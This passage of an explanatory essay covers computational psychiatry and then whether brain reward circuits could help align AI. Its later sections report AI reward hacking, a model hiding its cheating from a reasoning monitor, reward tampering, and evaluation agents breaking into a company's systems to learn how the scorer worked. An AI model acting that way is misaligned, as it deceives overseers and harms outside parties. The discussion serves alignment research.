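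The scans fit the model's prediction but can't show that people need this part of the thalamus to switch rules, though experiments in mice come closer to showing it. Halassa and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues adapted a mouse decision task for people with schizophrenia. The patients made the same pattern of errors as mice did when researchers suppressed their mediodorsal thalamus with light. The patients' errors also correlated with the strength of the functional connection between the right mediodorsal thalamus and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

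This suggests a more specific problem than a general learning deficit, because an intervention in mice reproduced the patients' errors. But different faults can produce the same errors. For example, poor working memory could also make someone slow to notice that a rule has changed. A better test would be to stimulate the thalamic circuit in patients and see whether their performance improves.

### Different faults, identical choices

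The models themselves make some faults indistinguishable. In a standard model of choice between options A and B,

P(A) = σ(β × (V_A − V_B)),

where σ is the S-shaped function introduced earlier for reward models, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. A low β means more random choices. The model can also include reward sensitivity, ρ, so that a reward of 1 feels like ρ. Every learned value is then proportional to ρ, and only the product β × ρ affects behaviour.

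Suppose three people start with both values at 0, change them by half the error, and win 1 point each time they choose A:

| Person | ρ | β | First prediction error | P(A) after one win | P(A) after two wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 82% |
| Feels rewards half as strongly | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% | 68% |
| Chooses more randomly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 62% | 68% |

The last two people might need very different treatments, but more trials would not distinguish them, however many were run. The random choices in Pike and Robinson's conventional analysis could therefore have reflected a loss of pleasure in rewards. Brain recordings could in principle distinguish the two people, because their first prediction errors differ by a factor of two. But a scanner has no absolute scale for prediction errors, and medication or blood vessels might also cause a weak response. Researchers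 can learn more by adding other measurements, such as how much effort a person will make for a reward.

Task scores also vary considerably from one day to the next. Enkavi and colleagues (2019) gave 150 people a large set of tasks and questionnaires related to self-control twice, some months apart. The median reliability, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.3 for the tasks and 0.7 for the questionnaires. If a learning parameter truly correlates at 0.40 with a symptom, measuring the parameter with a reliability of 0.3 reduces the expected correlation to 0.40 × √0.3, or 0.22. A study would then need about 160 participants to detect the correlation reliably, instead of about 47. Many patient studies have fewer than 160. Longer tasks and better statistical models can improve reliability, but a score that separates two groups on average may still give little information about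 one patient.

No measure of a learning signal guides routine psychiatric treatment yet. One of the closest attempts used a different kind of measure, a computer test of how patients recognize emotions in faces. Browning and colleagues (2021) combined this test with a symptom questionnaire to predict whether an antidepressant would work, so that doctors could change the treatment early. They tested the procedure in 913 patients in five European countries. After eight weeks, 56% of patients whose doctors received the predictions had responded to treatment, compared with 52% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

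Halassa and colleagues put more hope in SlowMo, a therapy with a phone app that teaches people with paranoid delusions to slow down and consider other explanations. It targets the tendency to reach conclusions on little evidence, which more than 70 studies have examined in people with psychosis. They write that a trial showed significant improvements in delusions. That trial, by Garety and colleagues (2021), included 361 people and found benefits on several measures, but the effect on its main outcome, paranoia after 24 weeks, was small and not statistically significant. Everyone in the therapy group also received the same basic programme, regardless of how they would have performed on a reasoning task. To test whether such a task can guide treatment, a trial would have to give it to patients first, then compare therapy chosen by their results with therapy chosen in the usual way.

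## Arguments that the brain's reward signals could help align AI

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend without harming people. Some researchers working on it hope to give machines learning signals like those in a healthy brain. Most people care about others to some degree, and if inborn rewards are part of the reason, a machine with similar rewards might come to care about others too.

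### The argument and its versions

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers will train advanced AI at least partly by reward.
2. Human concern for others depends on inborn circuits that produce rewards.
3. Researchers can describe those circuits compactly enough to write them as code.
4. The code would have a similar effect in a machine.

Byrnes defends all four, with many qualifications. He expects developers to build what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would learn to model the world and evaluate its own plans. A reward function, the part of the program that calculates rewards, would train its evaluations of plans. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) calls the choice of reward function by far the most important way to influence such a system. Byrnes reasons that if people are capable of bringing about a good future,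 sufficiently human-like machines probably are too, and if people aren't, there is no hope anyway. The weak point in this argument is that nobody knows which human features a machine would need to be sufficiently human-like.

Marblestone argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals, which evolution refined for each species. He calls his version of the argument the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, a play on Rich Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that general methods with enormous computing power beat hand-crafted designs. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He would copy the brain's way of teaching itself without copying the brain exactly, and he warns against overselling this as a quick route to alignment.

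Mineault and colleagues would infer human rewards from behaviour and brain recordings, then transfer only the desirable ones to a machine, so that it doesn't inherit our aggression. But as with the mouse in the tunnel, different rewards can fit the same observations and still lead to different choices in new situations, and a powerful AI would create many such situations.

Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment may be a problem of missing objectives. Developers scale up a learning system and then add a reward model based on human ratings, whereas an animal has many drives that keep each other in check. But examples in the same preprint show that having many drives doesn't prevent an animal from pursuing the wrong things when its environment changes quickly. Sugar, addictive drugs and social media exploit human drives that evolved in other conditions, which Chen and Macosko compare to an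 AI that was supposed to win a boat race but spun in circles collecting power-ups.

Marblestone also mentions a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton has become more optimistic about alignment because maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence a more intelligent and powerful mother. This is one of the few examples of the weak influencing the strong in this way. But evolution favoured the instinct because the baby carries its mother's genes, and a machine would have no such history. A mother also decides most things for her baby, and most adults would not want an AI to treat them that way.

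### How much reward shapes language models

Developers already use rewards to train language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as central to improving these models on complex reasoning tasks. But the alignment argument requires that rewards shape a system's motives as well as its skills.

Byrnes himself doubts that rewards are the main influence on today's models. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model gains in training. This is plausible, since a reward is only one number for a whole answer. He also points out that the reasoning that models write before answering is still mostly readable. Imitating people's writing produces readable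 text, but rewarding only the final answer gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable.

One reader objected that the quantity of information is a poor guide to its importance. Storing facts about bakeries and capital cities takes a lot of information, but a much smaller change might alter a model's goals. Byrnes broadly agreed. The estimate therefore explains where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but reward could still have a large effect on its motives.

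Marblestone concedes that if language models are enough to reach general intelligence, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes thinks they are not enough. He believes people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will. Part of his reason is that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning, as he argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026). A reader replied by citing a method from the company Sakana that immediately updates a model from a document.

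Progress in 2026 makes Byrnes's doubt harder to defend. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games, which is close to the ability he has in mind. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test appeared in March. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the standard conditions.

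Language models have also produced new mathematical proofs. Byrnes argued in July that mathematicians could quickly understand such results with concepts they already had. He contrasted them with AlphaZero, a program that played against itself and within days surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go. The distinction is fair, but language models could achieve a lot without proving him wrong. He admits he finds it hard to turn the supposed limitation into concrete predictions. His forecast could be right, but the alignment argument shouldn't depend on it.

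AI may not have to resemble the cortex for the brain's reward signals to be relevant to aligning it. Byrnes thinks his main warning about rewards would apply equally to language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning. The more developers rely on rewards, the more relevant the brain's solution becomes.

### Rewards for not getting caught

Byrnes argues for a field of research he calls reward function design. His *Reward Function Design* (2025) introduces the term "behaviorist" for a reward function that depends only on actions and events visible from outside. Such a function can punish only the lies that someone detects.

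Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for an honest answer, 2 for a successful lie and −10 for a lie that its trainers detect. If they detect a fraction p of lies, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p.

At a detection rate of 20%, lying earns an average reward of −0.4, which is less than honesty earns. Once the AI lies well enough to reduce the detection rate to 5%, lying earns an average of 1.4, which is more than honesty earns, so the same reward function now trains the AI to lie. A harsher penalty lowers the detection rate at which this happens but doesn't remove the problem.

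Byrnes contrasts this with a thought experiment about people. An all-powerful being offers someone a small treat for their spouse in exchange for destroying a distant planet full of happy aliens, and nobody will ever find out. Most people would refuse. Byrnes argues that they would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, so the human reward function reacts to more than visible consequences.

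Byrnes uses fear of spiders to explain how this could work. An inborn circuit can detect a big spider in view, but it can't directly detect one hiding nearby. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect the belief that a spider is nearby to the inborn reaction, so that the belief itself produces a negative reward. Sympathy for a friend who is suffering far away would work the same way.

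An artificial version would have to read the AI's internal activity and base some of the reward on it. The risk is that the AI would learn to think in ways that the system reading its activity misinterprets. In a similar case, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalized a model for writing down its intention to cheat. After enough training, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Their monitor read only the model's written reasoning, so the result doesn't prove that reading internal activity would fail too. If Byrnes's theory is right, the brain must have some protection against this problem, but the protection is incomplete because people do deceive themselves.

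AI agents already act on how people score them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, and that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The designers wanted to measure the agents' skill within the test, but the agents treated the scoring system as a target. The case doesn't establish which training rewards caused this, but it shows how far agents may go when a score doesn't match its designers' intentions.

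### A reward is not automatically a goal

Even a perfect copy of human rewards might not produce human values. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues against assuming that a trained system wants reward. He says reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever processes led to it, as in shard theory. A robot rewarded for picking up trash may therefore come to want clean rooms, or simply to like picking things up, without wanting the reward signal. Turner concludes that a reward function isn't a statement of the agent's goals.

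A designer would therefore have to consider the machine's experiences and their order, as well as its rewards. Two people with similar inborn drives can grow up with very different politics and loyalties. On Turner's view, the choice of reward still matters because it determines which tendencies grow stronger, but a designer can't just install human rewards and expect human values to follow.

Byrnes also distinguishes reward from what an agent values. People often avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, and so deliberately change their own future rewards. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see it as an agent escaping the control of its training.

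The two differ over what happens as learning continues. Byrnes expects training to bring a brain-like agent's desires ever closer to the reward function, until the agent exploits every mistake in it, which he calls over-sculpting. Developers could stop updating the desires earlier, but as the agent learned new concepts, its old desires would no longer mean what they used to (under-sculpting). He has no solution, though by July 2026 he leaned towards continuing the updates.

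The evidence so far largely supports Turner's view of current models. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious kinds of cheating, starting with simple flattery, then gave it access to the code for its own reward. It altered that code in well under 1% of trials. Turner nevertheless considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing idea of seeking it.

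### Inborn kindness and inborn cruelty

Studies of parental care provide some of the best evidence that caring for others depends partly on inborn circuits. Wu and colleagues (2014) studied a group of neurons in the mouse medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons, the males stopped attacking the pups and groomed them. Destroying many of the neurons impaired parental care in both sexes.

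The experiment shows that deep circuits can control caring behaviour, but not that they produce the rewards from which an animal learns to care. Feeling compassion for a stranger is also very different from grooming a pup. In people, Viding and colleagues (2005) compared identical and non-identical twins aged seven. They estimated that genes account for about two-thirds of the difference between children with very callous, unemotional traits and other children. Genes might have this effect through inborn rewards, but also through differences in attention, fear or learning.

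People are also often cruel, so copying human motives could be dangerous. Byrnes agrees and wants to leave some of those motives out of AI. He thinks related circuits produce four kinds of social reward, depending on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| What the other person is doing | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling good or bad in general | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good |
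| Thinking about oneself | Approval Reward: being liked feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

Programmers might remove the two enemy rewards by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". But Byrnes thinks people understand others partly by briefly simulating their emotions, so a machine that couldn't feel spite might misread spiteful people. It may need a little spite, perhaps only during training, or some other way to recognize it in others.

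However, removing spite would not remove all cruelty. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone mocks a stranger's unfashionable jeans and feels proud because his friends would approve. His cruelty comes from Approval Reward, a drive that could also make a machine treat outsiders badly to please the people it admires.

The machine would also have to apply sympathy to the right things. It might care as little about some people as most of us care about bacteria if its idea of a person were too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if that idea were too broad. Byrnes thinks people start to pick out whom to sympathize with through inborn detectors for faces, voices and gaits. But culture and self-interest also affect whom we care about, and engineers would have to control their influence too.

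### How long the description would be

The genome sets a rough limit on how complicated the inborn circuits can be. It has about 3 billion letters, and each letter carries 2 bits because it is one of four, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for the whole body. A language model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 million megabytes. The inborn part of human motivation must therefore need far less information than the weights of a large model.

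A short genome doesn't guarantee a short program, though, because genes work through the chemistry of a growing brain, and a programmer would have to replace whatever that chemistry contributes. Chen and Macosko expect that understanding the steering subsystem will require exhaustively characterizing thousands of cell types, because the subsystem has few shared principles that would let researchers skip the details. If that much detail matters, alignment researchers may not get a usable description in time.

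Byrnes argues that aligning AI would require only a small part of the brain's reward system. He believes play, loneliness, love and lust involve separate circuits that would be of little use in alignment, and he thinks a few rules for sympathy and approval could be enough. This is plausible as engineering, but nobody has located the circuits involved, and the drives he would leave out may affect how people's sympathy develops.

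### Restraint under greater power

A machine with only Sympathy Reward might strap people to tables and give them heroin, because it would want them to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward prevents this in people by making them proud of respecting others' wishes. A machine would need the right balance between the two rewards. He argues that some workable balance should exist, since very weak sympathy does nothing and very strong sympathy overrides everything else. That doesn't follow, because sympathy strong enough to be useful might already override respect for people's wishes.

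People's restraint may also depend on the chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A machine far more capable than people might invent lies that nobody could detect, and then it would never imagine getting caught. The lying example has the same weakness, although here the motive was supposed to be a human one.

Byrnes answers that fear of detection is not his main reason for being honest. He doesn't mind publicly disagreeing with people who will think less of him for it, provided he is confident he is right. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and he thinks this pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, though not automatically. To show that power doesn't always corrupt, he mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly humble. Lee is a poor example,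 since his government held some political opponents for years without trial. He also depended on other people, as any ruler does, while the machines in Byrnes's scenario would be further beyond everyone else's control than any human has ever been.

He therefore looks for ways to produce pride in honesty itself. A man may become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Byrnes fears that this route would teach an AI to seem honest to whomever it admired. Or the man may love wine first, then come to admire other enthusiasts and want to be like them. Byrnes prefers this second route for an AI, and would start by giving it an inborn dislike of confusion. The AI would enjoy understanding things, admire people who explain them clearly, and take pride in doing the same.

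He would use such an AI, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explain the options to people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less. Much of his evidence comes from examining his own motives, which he admits may be unusual. He next wants to study whether differences in the strength of inborn drives explain differences in personality. That could show whether people who dislike confusion tend to become scrupulously honest.

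### Tests in artificial agents

Researchers have tried simpler social rewards in artificial agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula that economists had developed to describe people's dislike of inequality. In plain notation, each agent's reward became

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

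Suppose one of five agents earns 10, the other four earn 2 each, and α and β are both 0.5. The leader is 8 ahead of each of the others, so its reward falls to 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. Each of the others is 8 behind the leader and level with the remaining three, so it is behind by an average of 2 and its reward falls to 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.

In one game, apples grew only if some agents spent time cleaning a river. A dislike of being ahead of others, which resembles guilt, helped groups cooperate. In another game, apples grew back slowly if agents picked too many. There, a dislike of being behind, which resembles envy, helped because agents punished those who took too much. This result complicates the idea of leaving out unpleasant drives.

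Yoshida and Man (2024) came closer to testing sympathy in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. Their simulated agents had to keep an internal state, such as energy, in a healthy range. In some versions an agent could observe its partner's state, and in others the partner's distress directly affected the agent's own state. Agents learned to help only in the second case, so knowing that another agent is in trouble is evidently not enough unless that trouble also affects the agent's own reward.

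But the programmers gave each agent direct access to its partner's state. A real machine would have to recognize human distress from faces, words and circumstances, the problem Byrnes's theory is meant to solve. The agents were also too simple to manipulate their partners or alter their own rewards.

Experiments on curiosity show how a reward inspired by human motives can go wrong. Burda and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for encountering things they predicted badly. In many video games the agents made progress without receiving any points. But when a maze contained a television with unpredictable channels, an agent could get endless reward by changing channels, and it took much longer to learn to explore the maze. Random images soon bore people, so human curiosity must depend on more than prediction error. Nobody has yet tested a reward function based on identified social circuits in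 an agent capable enough to exploit its flaws.

### Which rewards and which learning rule

Alignment researchers would need different kinds of knowledge from the steering subsystem and the cortex.

| | What alignment would need to know | What else the knowledge could do |
|---|---|---|
| Steering subsystem | Which rewards lead to concern for others, what triggers them, and how the brain balances them | Make learning more efficient, for example through better curiosity rewards |
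| Cortex and other learning areas | How rewards become lasting values, and how learned concepts such as another person's distress come to trigger rewards | Help developers build more powerful learning systems |

The detailed mechanism of cortical learning matters less for alignment than the brain's reward signals do. A developer who trains a network by backpropagation doesn't need to know whether the cortex stores its errors in dendrites or in separate neurons. But knowing the reward signals isn't enough, because Turner's argument implies that the same reward can produce different values in different learners. Researchers would also have to find out which features of human learning affect the values a learner acquires.

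Studying the cortex could therefore speed up AI capabilities more than safety. If someone discovered a learning rule that needs much less data than backpropagation, companies could use it at once, while a theory of compassion would still need years of testing. Byrnes's scenario starts with this danger, since he assumes that somebody already knows how the cortex learns. He says that most groups pursuing brain-like AI, including colleagues at his employer, the Astera Institute, are committed to publishing openly and dismiss the risk of extinction.

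He proposes studying the reward function instead. He thinks a simple reward function would be enough for a very powerful but dangerous AI, so understanding human kindness better would add little to its power. Marblestone, however, thinks evolution's specialized training signals help each animal learn what it needs. If so, discovering them could also make machines learn faster. The case for studying the reward function is therefore stronger for sympathy than for curiosity or attention to faces.

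A partial description could also be harmful if developers used it carelessly and assumed their system was safe. Byrnes has said he studies social instincts because they would probably be useful for safety, and that he isn't offering a finished plan. He also supports connectome projects, although a map of the whole brain would include the cortex. Researchers could reduce the risk by mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first, but they would still need to trace connections into the striatum and cortex to learn which signals act as rewards.
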